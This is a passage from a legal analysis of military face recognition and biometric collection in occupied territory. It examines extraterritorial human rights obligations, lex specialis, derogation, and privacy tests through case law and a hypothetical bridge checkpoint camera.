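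Talbot's description fits the collection of facial images better than other kinds of collection. No article limits how many residents a commander may photograph or how long he may keep the pictures. The rules on forced answers, blackmail and punishment are far more definite, and a commander can understand them without human rights law. Shehabi suspects that data rules have become attractive partly because occupiers ignore these older prohibitions. If so, that is a reason to enforce the prohibitions, but limits on collection would still help, because an army cannot blackmail anyone with a secret it never recorded.

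He also thinks lawyers should ask why a checkpoint exists before they examine its cameras. If an army maintains a checkpoint mainly to protect an unlawful settlement, more accurate face searches and shorter storage periods will not make the checkpoint lawful. The residents who have to walk through it would still be safer if the army kept less information about them.

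## Does human rights law bind an occupying power abroad?

Talbot and others want human rights law to supply the data rules that occupation law lacks. An occupier can resist this by denying that its human rights treaties apply outside its territory, or by accepting that they apply but arguing that occupation law takes priority.

### The case for a territorial limit

Article 2(1) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires each state to respect and ensure the rights of "all individuals within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". Israel and the United States read "and" to mean that a person must meet both conditions. A Palestinian in Hebron is subject to Israeli military orders, but Hebron is not Israeli territory. On this reading, the Covenant does not protect her from an Israeli face scan.

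Israel also told the UN that human rights treaties are meant to protect citizens from their own government in peacetime, while humanitarian law is meant to protect people in a conflict such as the one in the West Bank and Gaza. In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the Covenant, Israel accepted that the two bodies of law might converge in some respects but maintained that they remain distinct and apply in different circumstances.

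The United States also relies on the Covenant's drafting history, which supports its position more than its critics usually admit. In 1950 the American delegation, led by Eleanor Roosevelt, proposed adding the words "within its territory" because it feared that states might otherwise have to legislate for people abroad who were technically under their jurisdiction. It gave occupied Germany, Austria and Japan as examples.

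The best reply is that Roosevelt was worried about legislation, not soldiers' conduct. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, developed this point in a 2010 internal memo. He concluded that a state must *respect* Covenant rights wherever it has effective control, so its own agents may not violate them. Its duty to *ensure* those rights, for example by outlawing abuses by others, covers only people who are both in its territory and under its jurisdiction. The American government did not adopt his view. Even this compromise would cover a soldier who scans a resident's face, though perhaps not a private company that does so for its own purposes.

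Waters, in *An International Right to Privacy*, relies mainly on the Covenant's purpose. He borrows law professor Marko Milanovic's "Auschwitz rule", which says that if two readings of a human rights treaty are plausible, lawyers should prefer the one that would make Auschwitz a violation. A purely territorial treaty would have bound Nazi Germany at home but not in occupied Poland. Waters also warns that the territorial reading would leave foreign spying in peacetime almost unregulated, because most humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict. That warning applies less to an occupation, which humanitarian law does cover.

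Oddly, under the literal reading, an Israeli settler in Hebron would lose the Covenant's protection against his own government when he crossed into the West Bank, because he too would be outside Israeli territory.

### How the ICJ and the Human Rights Committee answered

The Human Rights Committee wrote in General Comment 31, adopted in March 2004, that a state owes Covenant rights to "anyone within the power or effective control of that State Party", even outside its territory. This includes people under the control of its soldiers abroad, however the soldiers gained that control. General comments carry weight because the Committee supervises the treaty, but they are not binding.

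The International Court of Justice reached the same result four months later in its *Advisory Opinion of 9 July 2004* on the separation wall. The judges accepted that the wording of Article 2(1) could support either reading. They chose the wider one because of the Covenant's purpose and the Committee's consistent practice. They also read the drafting history differently from the United States. In their view, the drafters wanted to stop people living abroad from claiming rights against their home state that only their state of residence could provide, and did not mean to free a state from its obligations when it exercises jurisdiction abroad.

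This account of the drafters' intentions does not really answer Roosevelt's example of occupied Germany. The argument from purpose is stronger. An occupier controls the police, the roads and the permits, and the local government often cannot protect residents from it. If the occupier's human rights obligations stopped at its border, residents would have no human rights claim against the state with the most power over them.

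In *Congo v Uganda* (2005), the ICJ applied its view in a binding judgment, holding Uganda responsible for its troops' violations of several human rights treaties, including the Covenant. It also found that Uganda's duty to keep order in Ituri under Article 43 of the Hague Regulations included securing respect for the applicable human rights law. This makes human rights part of an occupier's duties under occupation law itself. A state could still object that a treaty is not "applicable" abroad, but it would have to explain why the ICJ applied the Covenant to Uganda.

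The ICJ reaffirmed its position in its July 2024 opinion, in a passage that Zwanenburg quotes. GICJ, a human rights organisation based in Geneva, lists among the opinion's main points that the treaty against racial discrimination also applies abroad. That could matter for a database that contains only Palestinians, but the treaty does not cover distinctions between citizens and non-citizens, and Israel could argue that its database makes such a distinction. The ICJ excluded Israel's conduct in Gaza in response to the attack of 7 October 2023, so the opinion does not assess the face scans that began there the following month.

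The International Court of Justice's 2005 judgment bound only Congo and Uganda, and its 2004 and 2024 opinions were advisory. Israel's Supreme Court has avoided the question, assuming in *Mara'abe*, without deciding, that human rights treaties apply in the West Bank. Still, the view that these treaties bind a state only within its own territory now has little support beyond the governments that defend it. It is weakest in occupied territory, because a foreign state governs there.

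### How much control is enough?

The argument over "and" does not arise under the European Convention on Human Rights, because its first article protects everyone within a state's "jurisdiction" and does not mention territory. The Convention has never bound Israel or the United States. But the European Court of Human Rights has decided many more cases about armies abroad than the ICJ has, and its tests for jurisdiction show which kinds of biometric collection human rights law can cover. The court summarised those tests in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025).

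A state has jurisdiction over an area it effectively controls, whether through its own army or a dependent local administration. It must then secure all Convention rights there. The European Court of Human Rights developed this test largely in cases about northern Cyprus, which Turkey invaded in 1974. The test will usually cover an established occupation, and where it does, the state's obligations apply to surveillance by hidden cameras as well as by soldiers with phones.

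A state can also have jurisdiction over a person its agents control, most clearly in detention, even if it does not control the surrounding area. It owes that person only the rights relevant to their situation. In *Al-Skeini v United Kingdom* (2011), the court extended this jurisdiction to Iraqis killed during British security operations in Basra, because Britain had taken on some of a government's powers there. In *Jaloud v Netherlands* (2014), it found that Dutch forces had jurisdiction over people passing through an Iraqi checkpoint under their command, although the Netherlands was not an occupying power. Both cases concerned deaths, but a soldier at a checkpoint exercises the same authority over someone when he scans her face as when he stops and searches her.

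The court was more cautious about jurisdiction during combat. In *Georgia v Russia (II)* (2021), it held that Russia had no jurisdiction over its military operations during five days of fighting in 2008, because neither side controls an area while armies compete for it in "a context of chaos". In 2025 the court did not overrule that decision, but it found that Russia's attacks on Ukraine were planned and far from chaotic, and that they brought the people affected within Russia's jurisdiction. An army that has just entered a town can therefore no longer assume that the Convention does not yet apply.

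Jurisdiction is harder to establish when a state collects data from a distance. Zwanenburg and van de Put (2023), in *The Use of Biometrics in Military Operations Abroad*, start from *Carter v Russia* (2021), about the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko in London. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Russian agents who put poison in his teapot had physical power over his life, although they never detained him. Zwanenburg and van de Put argue that taking fingerprints, DNA or an iris scan involves similar closeness. Remote collection, such as filming from a drone, lacks that closeness. They suggest that "special features" might create jurisdiction in such cases, but they acknowledge that the court had used that idea only for the duty to investigate deaths.

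They also point out that Britain did not contest jurisdiction in *Big Brother Watch*, a case about bulk interception of communications, and treat its silence as legally significant. That silence is weak evidence that human rights law binds armies abroad, because Britain said it had not objected for a different reason: at least some of the applicants were clearly within its territorial jurisdiction.

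*Wieder and Guarnieri v United Kingdom* (2023) offers a better argument. Two people living abroad complained that British agencies might have intercepted their messages. The court found that Britain had jurisdiction because its agencies would have intercepted and searched the messages in Britain. By the same reasoning, a European army that photographed people abroad but ran the face searches on a server at home would be acting within its own territory. The argument is less useful against Israel, even if the 3.5 million photographs did go to a data centre near Tel Aviv, because the Covenant's wording refers to where the individuals are, not where the computer is.

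The Human Rights Committee and some other monitoring bodies go further. Under their test, called functional jurisdiction, a state is responsible if its conduct has a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on someone's rights. Zwanenburg notes that this would bring most military action abroad under human rights law. That breadth is one reason governments are unlikely to accept the test soon. People living under an established occupation don't need to rely on it, because the occupier already controls the area.

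### Which law prevails when both apply?

An occupier that accepts that the Covenant applies can still invoke *lex specialis* and argue that the law of occupation, being more specific, prevails over human rights law. In its broadest version, this argument would displace human rights law completely during a war. Early in the European case, Russia similarly argued that humanitarian law alone governed some of Ukraine's complaints.

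In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ held that the ban on arbitrary killing in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights continues in war, but that the law of armed conflict decides which killings are arbitrary. In 2004 it said that some rights fall under humanitarian law alone, some under human rights law alone, and others under both, and it again called humanitarian law the *lex specialis* (the more specific law). In *Congo v Uganda* it dropped the term and said that both bodies of law had to be taken into account.

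It is unclear whether occupation law or human rights law is more specific on biometric data. Occupation law has more detailed rules on what an occupier may do, while human rights law has more detailed rules on surveillance and personal data. Human rights law requires a precise legal basis for collecting data. According to ComplexDiscovery's summary of Scenario 35, an occupier might not need one if occupation law prevails as the special law.

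An occupier has a reasonable argument for treating occupation law as the special law. The states that drafted the Fourth Geneva Convention knew they were giving security powers to an army among people who might attack it, and chose broad wording for Article 27. Human rights law is designed for a government that can legislate in detail, while Article 43 of the Hague Regulations requires an occupier to leave local law alone as far as it can. A duty to write a full surveillance code might encourage an occupier to behave like the sovereign.

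The alternative is to read human rights law and the law of armed conflict together, as the European Court of Human Rights did in *Hassan v United Kingdom* (2014). British soldiers captured Tarek Hassan near Umm Qasr in April 2003, took him to a camp to establish whether he was a combatant, and released him within weeks. His brother complained that the detention was unlawful. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights lists the permitted grounds for detention, which do not include holding prisoners of war or interning civilians.

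Britain argued that humanitarian law should either displace Article 5 or change how it was interpreted. The judges refused to displace the article but, by 13 votes to 4, read it as permitting detention that complied with the Third and Fourth Geneva Conventions. The detention still had to respect Article 5's basic purpose of protecting people from arbitrary imprisonment. The dissenters thought the majority had added an exception that the treaty's text did not allow.

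Reading the laws together can also reduce protection, as it did in *Hassan*. An occupier could cite the case to argue that the right to privacy must accommodate the security powers in Article 27. But the court in *Hassan* could replace the usual safeguards with the grounds and procedures for detention in the Geneva Conventions. Article 27 has no rules on who may search a face database or when the army must delete a record, so if it displaced human rights law, nothing comparable would replace the lost safeguards.

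Human rights law and the law of occupation also conflict much less over surveillance than over internment. Article 5 did not allow wartime internment, but the right to privacy already allows interference for security reasons, subject to conditions. Article 27 permits security measures without requiring an army to scan every face, so an occupier can comply with both by keeping its measures within the conditions of the right to privacy. Zwanenburg similarly concludes that an occupier collecting facial images must respect human rights law unless it conflicts with a humanitarian rule that counts as *lex specialis*. Concern about excessive legislation is a reason to keep new rules narrow, and local law may already provide some of them.

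### The European Court's ruling on filtration

In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights applied this approach to "filtration", the forced screening of Ukrainians. It held unanimously that Russia had committed patterns of violations in Ukraine between May 2014 and September 2022, including violations of the right to private life. The court readily found jurisdiction over filtration because most of it happened in occupied areas that Russian forces controlled and the rest took place in Russia.

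Twenty-six other governments had intervened in the case, and in their joint submission they noted that the ICJ had called humanitarian law the *lex specialis* in armed conflict. The judges did not adopt the term. They held that humanitarian law helps to interpret Convention rights but never applies "to the complete exclusion" of them. They accepted that the two could sometimes conflict so directly that they could be reconciled only if the state had formally suspended the right.

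The court found that Russia had applied filtration systematically to anyone who wanted to leave, re-enter or move around occupied territory, including children as young as 14. Officials took fingerprints, palm prints and photographs, copied contact lists from phones, and recorded the phones' serial numbers. The judges thought the database was probably especially useful for identifying and watching people who opposed the occupation. They rejected Russia's defence that filtration was meant to register people and find combatants, because the measures went much further than that.

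Russia lost on the first condition for interfering with privacy, that the interference be "in accordance with the law". The judges said Ukrainian law could have provided a legal basis, because occupation law keeps local law in force, but Russia had not claimed that it did. Decrees by the occupation authorities might also have counted, partly because residents would suffer if courts treated every act of an unlawful administration as void. Russia had stopped taking part in the case and supplied no such decrees.

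The court also held that a measure is not lawful merely because Article 64 of the Fourth Geneva Convention may permit it. The power in Article 64 is too general, so the occupier has to turn it into specific rules with adequate guidance, and it may not add new rules if local laws are sufficient. Russia still needed clear legislation and strict safeguards, even though humanitarian law contains no general ban on security measures against civilians.

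An occupier that relies only on the broad wording of Articles 27 and 64 would fail this test, even if its security needs are real. *Digital Rights in Armed Conflict and the Ukraine v. Russia Decision* (Housen-Couriel and Lubin, 2025) calls the judgment a watershed because the court set specific legal and administrative limits on military data collection, which the ICJ had not done.

They also identify questions the judgment left open. The judges did not explain how the security powers in Article 27 fit with that article's protection of honour or with the ban on coercion in Article 31. Because Russia had no valid rules, the judges also did not have to decide whether collecting everyone's biometrics could ever be necessary. A future occupier that publishes a detailed regulation, limits access and sets deletion dates could argue that the judgment does not cover its programme. The violence that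 accompanied filtration also makes the case harder to compare with a less violent programme, although the finding on legal basis does not depend on that violence.

The judgment interprets only the European Convention and does not bind Israel. Housen-Couriel and Lubin note that it leaves open how the Covenant protects digital rights. But the Covenant also prohibits "unlawful" interference with privacy, so the judgment's reasoning about legal basis can be applied to it fairly easily.

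### Can an occupier suspend the right to privacy?

Both treaties let a state suspend, or "derogate from", some rights in an emergency. Under Article 4 of the Covenant, the emergency must threaten "the life of the nation" and the state must officially proclaim it. The state may then do only what the situation strictly requires. It must immediately tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it is suspending and why. Article 15 of the European Convention has similar conditions, but the notice goes to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. Both treaties list rights that a state may never suspend, such as freedom from torture, but privacy is on neither list.

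Israel does not appear to have suspended the right to privacy under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. When it ratified the treaty in 1991, it declared that it had been in a state of emergency since May 1948 and suspended only Article 9, on liberty, as far as necessary. The ICJ examined this notice in 2004 and concluded that the other articles still applied, in the occupied territory as well as in Israel. Not suspending the right to privacy does not amount to admitting that it applies to Israel's surveillance of Palestinians, because a state that thinks the treaty does not cover the West Bank has no reason to suspend it there.

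Russia did not derogate from the European Convention, as the judges noted in 2025. It remains a party to the Covenant and does not appear to have suspended the right to privacy under that treaty for the occupied regions either. Ukraine gave notice in 2015 that it was derogating from several rights, including privacy, and did so again after the 2022 invasion. Russia cannot rely on those notices, because a derogation changes only the obligations of the state that makes it.

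It is unclear whether a state can derogate because of a war it is fighting abroad. The Human Rights Law Centre, which intervened in the European case, told the court that no state had ever done so, but did not think this proved it impossible. In *Al-Jedda* (2007), the British judge Lord Bingham doubted that an overseas operation from which a state could withdraw would threaten the life of its nation. Israel could answer that objection more easily than Britain could in Iraq, because Israel has suffered attacks on its own territory. Israel would find it harder to show that the emergency strictly requires keeping facial data for decades on every resident, including people it has never suspected.

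A valid derogation would also leave occupation law in force. Both treaties forbid emergency measures that break a state's other international obligations, so an occupier that suspended the right to privacy would still have to obey the Fourth Geneva Convention's bans on coercion, intimidation and collective punishment.

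## What does the right to privacy demand of a biometric system under occupation?

Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with anyone's privacy, family, home or correspondence. It does not list acceptable reasons for interfering. The Human Rights Committee explained in 1988 that even an interference allowed by law can be arbitrary, because the interference must also be reasonable in the circumstances. In *Toonen v Australia* (1994), a case about a Tasmanian law against gay sex, the Committee took "reasonable" to mean proportionate to the aim and necessary in the particular case.

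Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights is more detailed. It protects private and family life, home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere with these only "in accordance with the law" and only when "necessary in a democratic society" for a listed aim, such as national security, public safety or preventing crime.

Where these treaties apply, both articles set much the same tests for a biometric system. The army needs a legitimate aim and a clear law that the public can access. The system must be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it. There must also be safeguards against abuse and a remedy for people whose rights the army violates. Most of the detailed case law is European, but it is a good guide to what the Covenant probably requires of Israel and the United States.

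### A camera on the only bridge

Suppose an army occupies a town of 40,000 people, where a river separates most of the homes from the hospital, market and secondary school. After two bombings, the army puts a face recognition camera on the only bridge. The system compares everyone who crosses with a database that includes 60 wanted people. It automatically enrols anyone it does not recognise and keeps every photograph, template and crossing time indefinitely. The commander cites Article 43 of the Hague Regulations and Article 64 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, and publishes no rules.

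A nurse who lives on the east bank crosses twice a day, five days a week. After a year the army has about 500 records of her movements, although nobody has ever suspected her of anything.

The camera can interfere with privacy even though, as the commander might argue, people show their faces to everyone on the bridge. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a similar argument in *Rotaru v Romania* (2000). Romania's intelligence service held a file on the studies, politics and criminal record of Aurel Rotaru, a lawyer whom the communist authorities had imprisoned in the 1940s. Some of this was public, but the judges held that public information can become part of someone's private life when the authorities systematically collect and store it, and a record of 500 crossings fits that description well.

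In *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), the court added that merely keeping someone's fingerprints interferes with private life, because they can identify a person precisely in many different situations. Zwanenburg and van de Put conclude that Article 8 probably covers all the biometric data that armies systematically collect, store and share. In *Bridges* (2020), a challenge to police face recognition in Cardiff, an English court went further and treated even a scan that the police deleted almost at once as an interference. The army therefore has to justify scanning the nurse, enrolling her and keeping her records.

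### Can military orders provide the legal basis?

Rotaru won because Romanian law let the intelligence service gather and archive information on national security without defining what the service could record, about whom, in what circumstances or for how long. Articles 43 and 64 have the same defects. Nobody could tell from "public order and civil life" that a camera would record their journey to work, or when the army would delete the record. The European Court addressed this kind of problem in 2025, when it required Russia to turn its general powers under occupation law into specific rules.

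An occupier can reasonably reply that it can write those rules. Military commanders have long governed occupied territory through published orders, and Israel set up identity cards and a population registry in the West Bank by military order in 1969. The commander at the bridge could publish an order in the residents' language that allows face searches there. *S. and Marper* suggests that the order should include rules on how long the army keeps data, how it stores and uses them, who else may have access, and how it protects and destroys them. The order need not reveal the names on the watch list, because the court has never required states to tell suspects in advance when they will be under surveillance.

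Zwanenburg and van de Put see a difficulty with relying on the army's own national law instead, because people can hardly be expected to consult foreign statutes, especially in a foreign language. They also consider whether a law of the host state or a Security Council resolution could provide the legal basis, and note that the European Court has not excluded either. Under occupation, the host government is unlikely to pass a law to help the occupying army, although its existing police legislation may already cover identity checks. Resolution 2396, which requires states to collect biometrics to identify terrorists, is no more precise than Article 64 about ordinary residents.

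An occupier's published order does not always count as "law" under the Convention. According to Strasbourg Observers (2024), a blog about the European Court's case law, the judges in the court's 2024 Crimea judgment noted that Russia had immediately replaced Ukrainian law across the whole peninsula without regard to the needs of the population, the security of its own forces or orderly government. These are the reasons for which Articles 43 and 64 let an occupier change the law. Because Russia had exceeded those limits, the judges refused to treat its legislation as "law" under the Convention.

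The bridge order would be much easier to defend than Russia's wholesale change, because it would add only one set of rules in response to two bombings. But the commander would have to show that the existing local law was inadequate. If a local statute already let the town's police search photographs with a judge's approval for each search, an order that just removed the need for that approval could violate both occupation law and the right to privacy.

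### Would a less intrusive system do the job?

Finding people who plant bombs is clearly a legitimate aim. The army would have a weaker case if it also intended the camera to remind residents of its authority, because Article 8 does not list that aim. Courts rarely decide a case on whether the aim is legitimate, because governments can nearly always cite security, so most of the argument is about necessity and proportionality.

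*Glukhin v Russia* (2023) is the European Court's main decision on face recognition. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police found pictures of his protest on social media, identified him, and arrested him in the underground a week later. He said officers told him the station cameras had recognised him. A court fined him for failing to give notice of his demonstration. Russia neither confirmed nor denied using face recognition, but the judges accepted that it had, partly because Russian law did not require the police to keep a record that he could have used to prove it. They found violations of his rights to privacy and free expression, and held that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester who endangered nobody met no pressing social need.

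*Glukhin* does not prevent the army from looking for its 60 suspects, because bombing is far more serious than protesting with a cardboard figure. *Bridges* gives some support to that part of the system. South Wales Police compared the faces of people in the street with a watch list of several hundred and automatically deleted the templates of everyone who did not match. The Court of Appeal accepted that the interference was proportionate. The police still lost, because their rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras, and because nobody had properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex.

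It is much harder to justify enrolling everyone else and keeping their data. In *S. and Marper*, police arrested an 11-year-old boy known as S. for attempted robbery and Michael Marper for harassing his partner. A court acquitted S., and prosecutors dropped the case against Marper. The police kept both their fingerprints and DNA anyway, under a law that allowed this for anyone they had suspected of a recordable offence. All 17 judges found a violation. They objected to the "blanket and indiscriminate" power, which applied regardless of the seriousness of the offence or the suspect's age and had no time limit.

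In that case, Britain produced figures showing that thousands of retained DNA profiles had later matched material from crime scenes, including some murder scenes. The judges accepted that the database helped the police but were not satisfied that those matches depended on permanently keeping every unconvicted suspect's data. The army would likewise have to show how many bombers it found only because it had enrolled everyone.

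The commander could try to distinguish the case by arguing that a database of the whole town singles nobody out. That answers the part of S. and Marper's complaint about the stigma of being treated like convicted criminals, but it makes the indiscriminate collection worse, because the British police had at least suspected them of something before taking their fingerprints.

A better argument for keeping data is that the army may need to look back after an attack. If a bomb explodes on Tuesday, soldiers will want to know who crossed the bridge on Monday. This justifies keeping recordings for a limited time, perhaps two weeks, and keeping footage related to an attack for longer. It does not justify keeping a four-year-old record of the nurse going to work.

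Zwanenburg similarly argues that when an army captures someone's biometrics only to compare them with a database, it should not routinely store the new data. He and van de Put had earlier argued that collection on the scale of the American programme in Afghanistan was unlikely to be proportionate. They suggest that an army should normally delete its data by the end of the operation. That deadline does little to limit retention when an occupation has no end in sight, so the order for the bridge would need fixed dates for deletion.

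The necessity test also applies to the choice of equipment. Face recognition that works adequately at noon may make too many errors on a badly lit bridge at night. Daragh Murray, whom Zwanenburg cites, thinks that human rights law requires states to assess such effects before they deploy a system, and he gives a very similar example about identifying targets. After such an assessment, the army might switch the camera off after dark and check identity cards by hand.

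### Safeguards and a remedy

*Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021) is probably the most useful case for an army that wants to scan everyone. After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, journalists and rights groups challenged Britain's bulk interception of international communications. The European Court held that bulk interception is not unlawful in itself, even though it captures the messages of huge numbers of people whom nobody suspects. States may use it to discover unknown threats.

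But Britain lost because its safeguards were inadequate. The judges reasoned that the intrusion grows as the authorities move from capturing messages to searching them, reading them, and keeping or sharing the results, so safeguards must cover every stage. A body independent of the government must authorise the operation at the outset, and independent supervision and review must follow. In Britain, a minister had authorised the interception, the warrant applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and analysts could search for a particular person without prior internal approval.

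Similar safeguards could work on the bridge. Someone outside the army would approve the camera and its purpose before soldiers switched it on. Written criteria would govern the watch list. An intelligence officer who wanted to see the nurse's crossings would need approval and a reason, and the system would record the search. The analogy is limited, though, because the British system discarded most messages after automatic filtering, while the bridge system keeps everything. Interception also does not stop anyone in the street or prevent them from reaching a hospital.

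The independence requirement is difficult for any army to meet. According to Zwanenburg and van de Put, judges should normally supervise the use of biometrics. For uses that resemble secret surveillance, another body may do so if it is independent and has real powers. An officer in the chain of command of whoever ordered the surveillance does not qualify. They found no public evidence that any state in the European Convention system had independent supervision of its armed forces' biometrics. If none did, even European armies that have not occupied any territory would fail the requirement.

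Data security matters even when an army collects relatively little. Mauritius required its citizens to have their fingerprints stored on the chip of an identity card. In *Madhewoo v Mauritius* (2021), the Human Rights Committee found that this arbitrarily interfered with privacy under Article 17 of the Covenant, because the government had not shown that it adequately protected the data on the cards. Storing a template on a card is less intrusive than storing it in an army database, but it is lawful only if strangers cannot easily copy the data. The decision is particularly relevant to occupiers outside Europe because it interprets the treaty that binds them and concerns people not suspected of a crime.

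Both treaties also require an effective remedy. Rotaru's file wrongly recorded that he had belonged to a far-right movement as a student. The service had confused him with another man of the same name, and it took him years of litigation to get a court to declare the information false. The system could similarly confuse the nurse's face with a suspect's. An effective remedy would have to let her find out that soldiers kept stopping her because of a match, have someone independent of the unit that runs the camera examine it, and get the record corrected.

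Talbot wrote in *Automating occupation* in 2021, before Red Wolf became public, that from what is publicly known, Israel's use of face recognition for surveillance in the occupied territory does not appear to satisfy these tests, even with allowances for occupation law. His caution is sensible, because a secret order or an internal deletion rule might exist. But a secret order would do little to satisfy the tests, since a legal basis has to be accessible to the people it affects.

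### Does consent mean anything?

If an army claims that residents consented, their consent must be genuine and informed, and Zwanenburg warns against presuming it too easily when one side has so much more power. The nurse can technically refuse to look into the camera, but then she cannot get to work, so her decision to walk onto the bridge does not show that she consents.

People are under even greater pressure to accept surveillance when they need food. In July 2025 the Associated Press reported a contractor's account that some cameras at American-run aid sites in Gaza had face recognition software, and that Israeli soldiers watched the screens. The company that employed the contractors denied gathering intelligence or using biometrics. If the account is accurate, people looking for food had no realistic chance to object, and some may not have known about the face recognition.

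Aid organisations have a legitimate reason to register people, because it stops anyone from collecting several families' rations. They can often do this with numbered cards, or by checking a person against a biometric template stored on their own card. An occupier has less excuse for requiring a face scan for food, because Article 55 of the Fourth Geneva Convention already obliges it to ensure the population's food supply as far as its means allow.

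Consent is more plausible if people can refuse without being worse off. Suppose the bridge had a second lane where a soldier checked cards by hand, the wait was about the same, and nobody recorded who chose it. People who still chose the camera for convenience would have made a real choice. If the manual lane took two hours, most people would use the camera only to keep their jobs.

Without consent, the army has to rely on its published law and the necessity of the scan. The lack of consent does not itself make the system unlawful, since police routinely take suspects' fingerprints without it. Consent could not fix the system's other defects, because nobody can give informed consent to uses the army has not yet decided on.

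### When the camera scans only one population

Article 27 of the Fourth Geneva Convention prohibits discrimination only among protected persons, but the prohibition in human rights law is broader. Article 26 of the Covenant guarantees everyone equal protection of the law and prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, religion and national origin. Article 14 of the European Convention prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights, including privacy. Settlers and residents under the same occupier's control can both rely on these articles, so a court can compare how the army treats them.

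Amnesty International's *Inside the Israeli authorities' surveillance machine* describes Palestinians in Hebron as the only racial group required to use the checkpoints where witnesses encountered Red Wolf. Suppose the invented town also has settlers, who cross the river on their own guarded road, which has no camera. The commander would argue that the difference in treatment is based on nationality and security, because the bombers came from the town, not the settlement. States do treat foreign nationals differently in many areas, including border control and migration.

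*Timishev v Russia* (2005) is strong authority against a purely ethnic rule. In June 1999 police at a checkpoint in the North Caucasus turned back Ilyas Timishev because they had orders not to admit Chechens. The European Court held that no difference in treatment based exclusively or decisively on ethnic origin could be justified in a modern democratic society. If the army's system selects people to scan by ethnicity, the army cannot justify it with a general reference to terrorism. If the system distinguishes by citizenship, the court still requires very weighty reasons, but the army has a better chance of justifying it.

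A watch list containing only local residents is not discriminatory in itself if the army has evidence against each of them. The problem arises when the army enrolls everyone in one group and leaves the other out. In 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had failed to secure several rights in occupied Ukraine, including the right to private life, without discrimination based on political opinion and national origin. An occupier therefore cannot dismiss the equality rules as applying only in peacetime.

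The commander could also install a camera on the settlers' road. That would remove the most obvious inequality, but it would add more innocent people to the database. Equal treatment also depends on who is delayed and who is arrested, and residents might still be worse off if the army stopped them on a doubtful match but let settlers through. Unequal accuracy creates a similar problem. Zwanenburg notes that researchers have repeatedly found that face recognition fails more often for women and people of colour.

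### Movement, family visits and protest

The bridge camera also affects freedom of movement within a territory, which Article 12 of the Covenant protects. The Human Rights Committee requires states to restrict it only by the least intrusive measure that could work. If the gate stays closed whenever the system fails to recognise someone, a technical failure can keep a resident from a medical appointment. The army could avoid most of this harm by letting unrecognised people cross after an ordinary card check.

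The system may also harm family life, though less visibly. The nurse's brother lives in another town and visits their mother on the east bank every Friday. If his first crossing puts him permanently in an army database, he may decide to come less often. Article 17 and Article 8 both protect family relationships, so the army would have to count this effect when it assesses proportionality. The effect is hard to measure, since people also stay at home because of fighting or the cost of petrol. If crossings fell immediately after the camera was installed, and did not fall similarly elsewhere, that would be reasonable evidence of it.

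The database poses a more serious risk to protesters because it can identify a crowd after the event. An Israeli military order of 1967 requires a permit for political gatherings of ten or more people in the West Bank. Before face recognition, soldiers could arrest the people they caught at an unauthorised march. With a complete face database, they could also identify the others from video and visit them at home. In a 2020 comment on the right of peaceful assembly, the Human Rights Committee stressed that people do not lose their privacy by gathering in public. An order for the bridge should therefore expressly forbid database searches for people who merely attended a demonstration. *Glukhin* suggests that such searches would be very hard to justify even if the demonstration broke a permit rule.

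### How much does violence change?

*S. and Marper*, *Rotaru*, *Glukhin* and *Big Brother Watch* all arose from peacetime policing or intelligence work within a state. None of the judges had to consider soldiers who might come under fire while checking identity cards. British police could find a suspect through neighbours, employers and bank records, while an army new to a hostile town might have few such sources. The cases are therefore good authority on what counts as an interference and on the need for clear rules, but weaker on how much collection is proportionate during an insurgency.

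*Murray v United Kingdom* (1994) is closer to an army's situation. In 1982 British soldiers arrested Margaret Murray in Belfast on suspicion of collecting money for IRA weapons. They recorded her personal details, photographed her without her knowledge, and released her without charge about two hours later. The European Court found no violation of her privacy. Given the threat of terrorism in Northern Ireland, it accepted that the army could record basic details of an arrested person and even of others who were present. An occupier can fairly cite this case to support collecting some information on people who turn out to be innocent. But the soldiers had arrested a particular suspect under a specific statute, and the case did not involve photographing the general population.

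Some scholars would allow armies still wider use of biometrics during combat. In *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law*, Rosenzweig and Pacholska (2025) argue that the right to privacy does not preclude the use of biometrics in hostilities. They discuss identifying people whom an army intends to attack, so their argument supports checking a face against a list of fighters more than collecting biometrics from a whole town. Security needs can limit the right to privacy without removing it entirely. At a 2025 conference in Tallinn, Aleksi Kajander, a researcher at CCDCOE, suggested factors for judging how far a suspension of the right may go. These include the extent and type of hostilities, the army's control of the territory and the number of civilians nearby, according to *Report on the Conference on the Law Applicable to the Use of Biometrics* (Kajander, Zwanenburg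 and Myshina, 2026).

Leah West's view that intrusions become harder to justify as violence falls also implies that they become easier to justify as it rises. In her chapter of the book edited by Buchan and Lubin, she expects a state's privacy obligations in "times of sustained and intense violence" to be minimal, close to the limited protection that humanitarian law offers. The state should then concentrate on gathering the intelligence it needs to avoid harming civilians.

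Under West's approach, the army might lawfully scan everyone on the bridge in the week after a battle, when armed men are still hiding among the residents and nobody has had time to write detailed rules. Six months later, with an administration in place and only occasional attacks, it should have a published order, a short watch list and automatic deletion. After five quiet years, even a permanent camera would need a fresh justification. The army would also have to delete most of what it collected in the first week, because an emergency that justifies taking a photograph does not justify keeping it after the emergency has passed.

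The commander can answer that the town is quiet because of the camera. He may be right, and an army that removed every successful measure as soon as attacks stopped would be reckless. But if the army treats calm as proof that the camera works and violence as proof that it needs more cameras, no evidence could count against the system. The army could test the claim by deleting non-matches for three months while keeping the watch list, then checking whether it had missed an attacker whom the full database would have found.

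## Whose data protection law applies in occupied territory?

Data protection law can apply without an interference with private life, so it would cover the nurse who crosses the bridge even if the army held only her name on a ration list. The right to privacy also protects her from a house search in which soldiers record nothing, which data protection law would not cover. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists privacy and data protection as separate rights.

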